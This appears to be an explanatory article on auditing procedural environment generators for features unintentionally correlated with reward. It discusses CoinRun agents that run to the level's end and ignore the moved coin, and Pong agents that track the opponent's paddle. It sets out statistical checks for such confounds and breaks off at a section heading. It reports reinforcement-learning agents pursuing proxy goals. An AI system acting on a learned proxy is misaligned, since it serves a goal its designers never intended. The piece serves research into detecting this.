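# Auditing procedural environment generators for features correlated with reward

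## Generated levels, rewards and the CoinRun coin

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives numerical rewards. The environment is often a simulated game or maze, and researchers commonly use a second program, the generator, to build a new version for each attempt. A generator can make the reward correlate with a feature its designer never meant as the goal. If every maze has its prize in the top right corner, an agent can get the maximum reward by learning to go to that corner, and its training scores will look just like those of an agent that learned to find the prize. Auditing a generator means using statistical tests to search its output for such correlations, ideally before anyone uses the agent. No published audit appears to cover the whole path from the generator's settings to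 the trained agent's behavior, but research on flawed datasets, environment design and agents that learn the wrong goal covers parts of it.

### How an agent learns from generated levels

An agent meets its environment one time step at a time. At each step it receives an observation (a small color image, in the games discussed here), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number and very often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities for each action. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end, and a rollout is the recording of one episode under some policy. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

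G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.999, a common setting, a reward of 10 adds about 9.5 to the return if it arrives at step 50 and about 6.1 if it arrives at step 500. Training changes the policy in small steps to raise the average return.

A level is a single environment that the generator produces, such as a maze. The generator starts from a seed, an integer that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. It uses the seed to draw parameters, such as the density of walls or the position of an exit, and builds the level from them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the seed or the list of parameters the "context" of an episode. The context can change only between episodes, and it can affect everything about the game except the set of available actions. Here, a feature is any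 measurable property of a level, a moment of play or an episode. Some features are parameters, while others, like the length of the shortest path to the exit, depend on many parameters.

Training on generated levels therefore maximizes an average over levels. If Λ stands for the probability distribution from which the generator draws a level θ, the quantity that training pushes up is

V(π; Λ) = average over θ drawn from Λ of the expected return of policy π in θ.

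Levels the generator never produces do not enter this formula, so two policies that behave alike on every level in Λ have the same value, even if they would behave differently on other levels.

### Why designers use generators

Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, trace procedural generation to video game developers who wanted replayable games that needed less authoring work and less storage. Machine-learning researchers adopted it mainly to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a learned system to fit the particulars of its training examples. An agent that plays the same ten levels for millions of steps can do well by memorizing sequences of moves.

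For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built the game CoinRun to measure this effect. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With the stronger of two basic network designs, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99 percent of those levels but only 67 percent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the two figures were almost equal, at 98.0 and 97.8 percent. Another group trained on an unlimited supply of levels, and each agent saw roughly two million levels exactly once, according to OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. The agents in this group with the stronger design also solved 98 percent of new levels.

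CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that an agent must learn a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation" to master any of these games. This holds for the axes that the generator varies. For CoinRun, the paper lists the number and types of platform sections, the placement of crates, and the placement and types of obstacles, but not the position of the coin.

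CoinRun's seeds allow for about four billion levels, but any property that the generator holds fixed is the same in all of them. Other games in the suite also have fixed properties. In Ninja, the rewarded mushroom is at the end of the level, and in Climber, the final platform always holds a star. In Miner, by contrast, the exit's position varies between levels. Parameters that vary may also be correlated. In Leaper, a game about crossing roads and rivers, levels with more road lanes tend to have more water lanes.

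The usual test on new levels does not help either, because the test levels come from the same generator and share its fixed properties. Procgen's recommended protocol trains on 500 levels (200 in the easy mode) and tests on the generator's full range, which catches memorization. A score of 98 percent on unseen CoinRun levels shows that an agent can cross unfamiliar terrain, but not whether it was heading for the coin or for the place where the coin always is.

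### What happened when the coin moved

CoinRun is a side-view platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The saws, pacing monsters and chasms in between can each kill the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or, in the original version, after 1,000 steps.

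Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and was worth 10 points. For the test, they put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents still jumped the gaps, dodged the monsters and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. This behavior was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

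Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with another learning algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many, and got the same result. They also ran the trained agents in a version where the coin was invisible, and the scores hardly changed. When the coin was out of place, the agents earned reward only by bumping into it on the way. In both studies, varying the coin's position during training made the failure much rarer.

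The CoinRun case illustrates most of the terms an audit needs. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, here collecting the coin. A proxy is another goal that leads to similar reward during training, here running to the right. A confound is the feature of the levels that lets the proxy earn reward. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reward alone does not distinguish the two goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent stays capable under new conditions but pursues the proxy.

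A single failure isn't enough to show which proxy an agent has learned. "Run to the right" and "go to the end wall" fit the CoinRun training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

Features other than position can also be confounded with reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes, with a new maze for every episode. The rewarded object had the same color and shape throughout a training stage, for example a red cross. Changing the walls did not separate color from shape, so nothing in the reward favored one over the other. When later given two objects at once, agents tended to follow shape more strongly than color.

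In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, and it can earn less reward than an incompetent agent would. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of a 3D landscape upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they instead paired the agent with a partner that visited targets in the wrong order, it followed the partner skillfully and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned zero or one point.

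The CoinRun failure also differs from a misspecified reward, where an agent scores highly by doing something the designer dislikes. The CoinRun agents scored poorly in the test on the same reward function that had trained them, which rewarded only getting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin to illustrate that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when the intended goal is perfectly specified. Checking the reward code would have revealed no error, because the fault was in the distribution of training levels. In those levels, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so the learning algorithm's inductive biases determined which goal the agents learned.

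### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level gives no training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy, because an agent that does so already earns the maximum reward.

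Moving the coin in CoinRun does not always produce a level where an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right earn different rewards. With the coin at the right end, both earn 10 points. With the coin on a high ledge halfway along, the agent that seeks it still earns 10, while the agent that runs right passes below and earns nothing. But if the coin lies on the ground in a narrow passage, the agent that runs right collides with it and also earns 10. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that treated the coin as invisible would hit it by accident, and compared their agents with that base rate.

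Levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy help little if they are rare. If one level in a thousand does so, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most a thousandth of the available return, or 0.01 points out of 10 in CoinRun. Across the five runs with unlimited levels and the stronger network in the original CoinRun study, the share of training levels solved had a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points, more than twice the largest loss the proxy could cause, so the loss would not be noticeable on a learning curve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general form of this result. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best average return. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy in every level. The theorem establishes that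 training can end in such a policy, but does not establish how often it will.

### What an audit is meant to do

An auditor draws a large sample of levels from the generator, measures their features, has one or more policies play them, and tests which features correlate with reward or with the intended goal. This produces a list of features unintentionally correlated with reward. For each one, the designer can weaken the correlation in the generator, add training levels that separate the feature from the goal, or build a test like the one with the moved coin. No standard protocol prescribes these steps. They follow from the definitions above, and the measurements come from established statistics.

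Most correlations with reward are harmless, and some reflect the task itself. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded exactly when it touches the coin, so touching the coin predicts reward perfectly. An auditor shouldn't report this as a defect, because touching the coin is the task. Avoiding saws also correlates with reward, because a dead character can't collect the coin. An auditor can't distinguish these correlations from harmful ones using statistics alone, and also needs a statement of the intended goal from outside the data. If the designers had wanted an agent that runs to the end of the level, and had used the coin only to mark that spot, the same levels would have produced the same statistics, but the coin would have been the confound.

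An audit also needs access to the generator's choices, which many benchmarks don't provide. Procgen gives its users a level number and a choice between easy and hard. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, describe the generation process as a black box and offer a modified version that exposes more than 200 parameters across the 16 games. A built-in function returns the values of parameters that the generator redraws in each episode, and the modified games take only about 10 percent longer per step. An auditor can put these values in a table with one row per episode and columns for the parameters, measured features and return. In the standard CoinRun game, though, the coin's distance from the end of the level is the same in every episode, so its correlation with return is undefined.

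## Which variables an audit compares, and features that never vary

Whether an auditor notices CoinRun's fixed coin depends on what each row of the data represents. If each row is a level, the auditor can see whether levels with more platform sections, say, bring lower returns. If each row is a time step, the auditor can see what the agent was doing when the reward arrived. An auditor can also leave reward out and measure how closely a proxy's cue follows the intended goal's cue, where a cue is any feature an agent could use to guide its actions. These comparisons have no settled names, so the names in the table are only descriptive.

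| Comparison | One row per | Variables | Example in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level comparison | level | a parameter or other level feature, and return | number of platform sections, and return |
| Time-step comparison | time step | a feature of the current state, and reward | whether the agent touches the coin, and reward |
| Cue comparison | state | the proxy's cue and the intended cue | distance to the end wall, and distance to the coin |

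These comparisons give very different results on the standard CoinRun levels, so running one does not cover the others. This is easy to miss because the same statistics work for each comparison.

### Comparing levels by their return

The entropy of a feature X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of levels in which X takes the value x. A feature that is true in half of the levels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a feature with the same value in every level has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the return G that disappears once the auditor knows X:

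I(X; G) = H(G) − H(G | X)

The mutual information between X and G can never exceed H(X) or H(G). The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

In CoinRun, the feature "coin at the end" is true in every level. Its entropy is 0, so its mutual information with return is also 0. Its standard deviation is 0 too, so its Pearson correlation with return is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A larger sample doesn't help, because the feature has the same value for all four billion seeds. Statistical software usually returns a missing value for the correlation and a zero for the mutual information, and the zero looks like a clean result. An auditor who relied on the level comparison alone would therefore approve the generator behind the best-known case of goal misgeneralization. By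 definition, both measures have this problem with any constant feature of any generator.

In CoinRun, the level comparison mostly picks up difficulty. Returns can differ between levels because some levels offer more reward than others, or because the agent succeeds in some and fails in others. In FruitBot, another Procgen game, the available reward varies with the number of fruits to collect. Every CoinRun level offers 10 points, so returns differ between levels only because the agent fails in some of them. According to Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The number of sections, the length and height of each section and the frequency of obstacles all depend on that choice, so these parameters correlate with one another and, through the agent's deaths, with return.

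Suppose an agent solves every level of difficulty 1, 99 percent of levels of difficulty 2 and 95 percent of levels of difficulty 3, so it solves 98 percent overall. The return has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and difficulty accounts for 0.019 bits of that, or 13 percent. Difficulty could easily top the auditor's list of suspicious features, although nothing is wrong with it, and the position of the coin would not be on the list.

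These numbers also depend on which agent plays. Tan, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, trained agents on nine Procgen games for 25 million steps and tracked the average score for each combination of parameters. In Ninja, a game about jumping between ledges, the agents scored well early in training on levels with few sections and small gaps, but only near the end on levels with many sections and wide gaps. The other games showed a similar shift from easy to hard levels. A parameter such as gap width can thus correlate strongly with return halfway through training and much less later. An agent that solved every CoinRun level would earn 10 points each time, so no feature could correlate with its return.

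Comparing levels can even produce a correlation with the wrong sign. In longer levels, the coin lies farther to the right, and the agent has more chances to die before reaching it. The coin's horizontal coordinate would therefore probably correlate negatively with return, and an auditor might conclude that nothing in these levels favors running right.

Testing features for correlation with return is still useful, because it detects features that vary with the available reward. If a generator left the coin out of all levels with a dark background, background color would correlate with the return of any competent agent.

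### Comparing time steps by their reward

The agent's position changes as it plays, so the effect of the coin's fixed position shows up in a table with one row per time step. In an episode where a competent agent reaches the coin at step 100, the feature "agent touches the coin" is false for the first 99 steps and true on the last. The feature "agent is at the end of the level" has the same values if the auditor defines the end as the spot where the coin lies. The reward is 0 for the first 99 steps and 10 on the last, so each feature predicts it perfectly.

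The mutual information is nevertheless tiny. With one rewarded step in 100, the entropy of the reward R is

H(R) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

This is the highest score that any feature can reach, because no feature can remove more uncertainty than there is. An auditor who expects strong relationships to measure whole bits might dismiss 0.081 as noise. The ceiling also moves with the length of the episode. An optimal CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, according to Cobbe and colleagues. One rewarded step in 50 gives a maximum of 0.141 bits, and one in 500 gives 0.021, so the same perfect predictor scores almost seven times higher in the shortest levels than in the longest. Dividing by the entropy of reward removes this effect:

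U = I(X; R) / H(R)

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient. It runs from 0, for a feature that carries no information about reward, to 1, for a perfect predictor. Both "agent touches the coin" and "agent is at the end" score 1.

The auditor has now found the confound. Once the auditor knows one feature, the other adds no information, so only the designer's statement of the goal can show which one was intended.

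Langosco and colleagues trained agents that included a critic, a component that estimates future return from the current image. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

A perfect tie appears only if the auditor defines the features the right way. Suppose "near the end" covers the last five steps of the 100-step episode instead of only the last one. The feature is then true on four steps without reward, and its score drops from 1 to 0.55, although the levels and the agent's behavior are the same. "Agent touches the coin" would look like a much better predictor than position, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the reward separates the two goals.

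The time-step comparison is worse at detecting features that describe actions. The permeable-wall test showed that the CoinRun agents had learned to keep moving right. If an agent moves right on 90 of its 100 steps, including the rewarded one, "agent moves right" has a mutual information with reward of about 0.0015 bits, or 2 percent of the maximum. The proxy that the agents learned would therefore be near the bottom of the auditor's list. Moving right brings the agent to the reward over many steps, but the comparison only measures how a feature relates to reward at the same step. Replacing the reward at each step with the sum of later rewards helps little when the agent always succeeds, because every step then leads to the same 10 points.

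A table of time steps also gives long episodes more weight. An episode that runs into CoinRun's original limit of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 rows without reward, while a quick success adds 50. In Ninja, Tan and colleagues found that most of the recorded steps came from hard levels for most of training, even though the generator drew all parameter combinations with fixed probabilities. If the auditor wants each level to count equally, each row needs a weight of 1 divided by the length of its episode.

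### Comparing one cue with another

The cue comparison handles the CoinRun case more directly. The coin lies next to the end wall in every standard level, so the agent's horizontal distance to the coin always equals its distance to the wall minus a small constant, and the Pearson correlation between the two distances is exactly 1. An auditor can measure this without a competent agent, because the relationship holds in any state, including those near the start where a random agent spends its time. The auditor needs to name the intended cue, but can then compare it with every other feature on the list. With 200 features, this takes 199 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 19,900.

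*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports this measurement for Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In the Atari version, the agent controls one paddle and a simple built-in program controls the other. The agent should use the ball's height as its cue. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6 percent, and two rank-based measures, the Spearman and Kendall coefficients, were 99.5 and 96.4 percent. The correlation is so high because the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay.

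By a rough calculation, an agent that inferred the ball's height from the opponent's paddle alone would usually be close enough to hit it. A correlation of 0.996 leaves an error of about 9 percent of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If that height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which the agent's paddle moves, the typical error is about 4 pixels, and the paddle is 16 pixels high.

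Delfosse and colleagues took this measurement after a trained agent had made them suspicious. They had built agents that receive a list of objects and the distances between them, then choose each action with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for these agents and for ordinary deep-learning agents that play from images. An ordinary agent that easily beat the visible opponent could not return the ball when the opponent was invisible. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's decisions, had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles as relevant.

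Hiding an object also produces images unlike any in training, which could disturb an agent for other reasons. An earlier experiment makes this explanation less likely. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, wrote a version of Pong and trained agents against an opponent that always tracked the ball. These agents frequently won. They then faced an opponent that tracked the ball only while it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. The ball and both paddles were still on the screen, but the agents did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of where the ball was.

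The high correlation shows that an agent could use the opponent as a cue, but doesn't explain why agents preferred it to the ball. Visibility may be part of the reason. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers in the Atari version, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. When Neuwirth and Riley enlarged the ball in their game, their agent could compete against a human. The ball alone is a sufficient cue. After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, newly trained agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

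Pong is not procedurally generated, and its correlation comes from a fixed rule of the game. The example therefore supports the method of measurement more than any claim about generators. The method also applies to generated environments because it needs only recorded states. It works even where rewards are rare. A random agent in Pong takes about 2,230 steps on average to win a point, so there are few won points to analyze, but most frames show both the ball and the opponent. However, a trained agent visits different states from a random one, and its own behavior can create or remove correlations.

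A high correlation between two cues does not always mean trouble. Imagine CoinRun levels that are all 100 tiles long, and an auditor who samples the agent's position evenly along them. The auditor records how far to the right of the agent the coin and the end wall are, with negative numbers for a coin that the agent has passed. If a is the agent's position, c is the coin's position and the two are independent, the correlation between the distances is

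r = √( Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(c)) ).

If the coin is always at the end of the level, Var(c) is 0 and r is 1. If the generator places the coin anywhere in the level with equal probability, r is still 0.71, because both distances depend on the agent's position. If it places the coin anywhere in the last 20 tiles, r is 0.98.

That last setting was harmless in at least one experiment. Recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show an agent that trained with the coin at random positions in the rightmost 20 percent of the level and learned to collect it wherever it was. A cue correlation of about 0.98 can thus occur in levels that teach the right goal, while one of 0.996 accompanied a failure in Pong. In CoinRun, an auditor can avoid this ambiguity by looking at the distance between the coin and the wall, which does not involve the agent.

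### Coverage checks and computed features

An auditor can check for constant features before computing any correlation. In this coverage check, the auditor generates several thousand levels, records the range, number of distinct values and entropy of every feature, and marks the features with zero entropy. The check needs no agent or rewards, so it can come before any training. It is a basic precaution in data analysis, but no benchmark discussed here prescribes it for level generators.

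An auditor has to measure the finished levels as well as record the parameters, because documentation and parameter logs can both be misleading about features that never vary. CoinRun's coin always goes at the end of the level, and Shah and colleagues had to modify the game to vary its position. A reader of the Procgen documentation could easily assume that the position already varies, because Cobbe and colleagues write that generators generally place objects by picking among the valid locations with equal probability, sometimes under constraints specific to the game. A parameter log like the one in C-Procgen, by Tan and colleagues, can also miss the fixed position, because it tracks values that the generator redraws, and the coin's position is never drawn.

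Even then, a simple list of measurements would miss the fixed coin. The number and length of CoinRun's sections vary, so the end of the level is sometimes close to the start and sometimes far away. The coin's horizontal coordinate varies with it and has a high entropy. Only a computed feature, the distance from the coin to the end wall, stays the same. Four levels with invented coordinates show the pattern:

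| Level | End wall | Coin | Distance from coin to wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| B | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| C | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| D | 66 | 65 | 1 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

CoinRun's generator varies the coin's coordinate, but it does not vary the coin's position in the sense that matters to the agent. The images are centered on the agent, so the agent sees only where things are in relation to itself and to one another, not their coordinates in the level. An auditor who checked only the coin's coordinate would miss this, which is a reason to include relative positions in a coverage check from the beginning.

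For numerical features, the auditor can calculate which weighted sums never vary instead of guessing which differences to compute. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features. The variance of a weighted sum with weights w is wᵀCw. If the sum has the same value in every level, this variance is zero, and w is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero. Standard software finds all such eigenvectors in one step. For the table above, the weights are 1 for the wall's coordinate and −1 for the coin's. The mathematics is standard, but using it to audit generators is a suggestion, not established practice.

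The same calculation would detect several real relationships between parameters. In the easy mode of Leaper, Tan and colleagues found only four combinations of road lanes and water lanes: zero, one, two or three of each. Each number has an entropy of 2 bits, but their difference is always zero. In Ninja, the probability of a bomb is 0 when the generator allows only the smallest gap, 0.25 when it allows two gap sizes and 0.5 when it allows three. Langosco and colleagues deliberately built a maze game with twice as many chests as keys in every training level, so the number of chests minus twice the number of keys was always zero.

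An auditor has to write features by hand for relationships that are not weighted sums, such as which of two objects is closer or which side of the agent an object is on. In CoinRun, "the coin is to the right of the agent" is true in every state before the agent touches the coin, so the feature has zero entropy. This reveals the "run right" proxy, which scored only 2 percent in the time-step comparison. A coverage check can find a constant feature like this only if someone has thought to include it.

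A complete list of constants would be long, and most of them would be harmless. In CoinRun, the character always starts on the left, there is always exactly one coin, and gravity always pulls down. For each constant, the auditor can ask whether the intended goal would still make sense if the value changed, and whether the agent might behave differently. Reversing gravity would change how the game works, so it would mainly test the agent's capabilities. Moving the coin leaves the goal intact but changes where a successful agent should go, so the coin's fixed position deserves attention. The original CoinRun study already included a game without this constant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins at random across the platforms. The agent had to explore the level and sometimes retrace its steps to collect them all.

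Features that vary only a little are harder to judge, because entropy does not measure how far apart the values are. If a coin is equally likely to be on any of ten tiles, its position has an entropy of 3.3 bits whether those tiles are next to each other or spread over the whole level, so the check must also include the range.

Neither number gives a safe threshold. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, and so sometimes far from its usual place, in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels. Agents then went after the coin far more often in the test, even though the feature "coin at the end" had an entropy of no more than about 0.14 bits across the training levels. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, the same researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. Agents did better on fully random mazes as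 the region grew, but moderate variation across all the training mazes left them using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

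## Correlation, mutual information and significance tests

After excluding the constant features, an auditor can measure how closely each remaining feature follows the reward or the intended cue. A measure of dependence gives the strength of the relationship, and a significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce one at least that strong. The auditor needs both because a generator can make so many levels that even a trivial relationship is statistically significant.

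### What each measure detects

The Pearson correlation only measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Suppose an agent always earns a single reward of 10 after between 50 and 500 steps, with each number of steps equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.99. The number of steps completely determines the return, but the Pearson correlation is −0.88 because the return falls exponentially with the number of steps.

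Rank correlations avoid this problem. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the values. For Kendall's coefficient, the auditor looks at every pair among n levels and counts the C pairs in which the two variables have the same order and the D pairs in which they have opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the example both coefficients are −1, because a longer episode always means a lower return.

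Rank correlations can miss a relationship that changes direction. Suppose a key is equally likely to lie in any of the five cells of a corridor, and the agent earns 10 when the key is at either end and nothing otherwise. The key's position determines the return, but all three coefficients are exactly 0 because the fall on one side cancels the rise on the other. An auditor who suspects a U shape can add the key's distance from the middle as a computed feature, which has a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with return.

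Mutual information detects the U shape directly. In terms of probabilities, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum covers every combination of values. For the corridor it is 0.97 bits, which is all of the return's entropy. It is 0 only when the variables are independent, and Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, describe it as sensitive to any relationship, not only linear ones. It also works for values without an order, such as wall colors. Its drawbacks are that it has no sign, so it does not show which way a relationship runs, and that it is harder to estimate.

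Pointwise mutual information (PMI) concerns one value of each variable, such as a red wall and a solved level:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Averaged over all combinations, it equals the mutual information.

Two features may also be related only because both depend on a third. Conditional mutual information measures what remains once the third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ]

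Suppose half of all mazes are large, and an agent solves 60 percent of the large ones and 90 percent of the small ones. The generator puts a torch in 80 percent of the large mazes and 20 percent of the small ones, and the torch does not affect whether the agent succeeds. The agent then solves 66 percent of the mazes with a torch and 84 percent of those without. The mutual information between torch and success is 0.032 bits, but it is 0 conditional on maze size.

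Conditioning on the wrong variable can create a relationship instead of removing one. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) gives the example of two medical conditions that each raise mortality. Among patients who died, those without one condition are more likely to have had the other. Similarly, if an auditor looks only at levels that the agent failed, those with few saws will tend to have wide gaps, even if the generator draws saws and gaps independently.

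### A test from language data

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, applied a standard test of proportions to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair has one of three labels: the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers assumed that no single word should give any information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the share to expect if word and label were unrelated, here one third. The test statistic is

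z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard deviation p̂ would have by chance, so z is how many standard deviations the observed share is from the expected share.

Gardner and colleagues tested a vocabulary of 28,000 words. At a significance level of 0.01, chance would produce about 280 false alarms for each label, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A word then needs a z-score of about 5 to be flagged, which chance produces once in 2.8 million tests. A word that occurs 100 times is flagged if one label accounts for at least 57 percent of its occurrences, and the threshold falls to 36 percent for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

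Earlier studies ranked words by PMI. Because the three labels are equally common in SNLI, that ranking depends only on p̂. A word that occurs once always gets the highest possible score for its label, so researchers had to choose arbitrary minimum counts. Very common words that lean slightly toward one label rank low by PMI, but the z-test flagged many of them. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment, where "near" ranked fifth.

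These slight leanings also appeared in a trained model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the average probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The average was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

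An auditor of levels can use the same formula, but p₀ has to come from the designer's intention, because some features of a level are supposed to predict where the reward is. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to 5,000 commonsense statements with unbalanced labels, and set p₀ to each label's share of the whole set. It left out words with fewer than 20 occurrences and found 83 artifacts among 3,852 words.

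Imagine mazes that end in two doors, one red and one blue, with the reward behind one of them. A sign in the maze shows which door is right, and the designer wants the agent to read it, so color should make no difference and p₀ is 0.5. In 400 levels the left door is red, and in 230 of those the reward is behind it. Then p̂ is 0.575 and

z = (0.575 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 3.0

Chance would produce a z this high about once in 740 tests. But if the auditor tests 200 features at a level of 0.01, the corrected threshold for z is about 3.9, which the red door does not reach. With the same share in 1,600 levels, z would be 6.0. The table compares the red door with two other invented features.

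| Feature | Levels with it | Reward on the left | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue in the hall | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Red left door | 400 | 57.5% | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Red left door | 1,600 | 57.5% | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| Mossy floor | 10,000 | 53% | 0.08 | 6.0 |

The statue has the highest PMI, although three out of three happens by chance one time in eight. There is much stronger evidence that the mossy floor correlates with reward, even though its PMI is the lowest.

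The definition of the feature also affects the result. Suppose that in another 400 levels the left door is blue and the pattern is mirrored, with the reward on the left in only 170. The auditor can then test the feature "the reward is behind the red door" on all 800 levels, twice as many as in the test of "the left door is red". The reward is behind the red door in 460 of them, which gives a z of 4.2 and passes the threshold.

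### Why significance is not enough

Over those 800 levels, the mutual information between the color of the left door and the side of the reward is only 0.016 bits. An agent that ignored the sign and always chose red would be right 57.5 percent of the time instead of 50.

Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts in a random 24 percent of SNLI than in the whole dataset because the smaller sample provided less evidence. A generator can produce as many levels as the auditor wants, so even tiny correlations can become significant. In a million levels where the left door is red, the auditor's threshold for 200 features would flag the color if that door were the rewarded one 50.2 percent of the time. That correlation corresponds to about 0.00001 bits, and an agent that relied on it would gain 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. Correcting for more tests does little to keep such small correlations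 from being flagged. Testing all 19,900 pairs of 200 features raises the threshold from 3.9 to 4.9 standard errors, and the auditor needs only about 60 percent more levels to detect the same correlation.

A significant correlation is more informative in a generator than in data that people have written or collected, where almost everything is slightly related to everything else. A program that draws two parameters separately makes them exactly independent, so even a tiny significant correlation points to something in the code that links them. Whether the link matters depends on the effect size, which the auditor should report with its uncertainty. For the red door in 1,600 levels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from 55.1 to 59.9 percent.

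There is no general rule for how small an effect is safe to ignore. Drenkow and colleagues examined 25,331 images of skin lesions, which researchers use to train programs that recognize malignant ones. They ranked attributes by their mutual information with the diagnosis, adjusted for the number of categories, and by how well a network could infer the attribute from the image. The image's year, height and width ranked highest, each with an adjusted mutual information of about 0.05, where 1 would mean that the attribute determines the diagnosis.

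To find out how much harm so little mutual information could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to images and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark carried as much information about the diagnosis as the real attributes did, the classifiers' AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) fell by about 0.2. This was a worst case, because the mark was easy to see and the test reversed its meaning. But the result shows that an auditor can't dismiss a few hundredths of a bit without further evidence.

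### Levels as the units of a test

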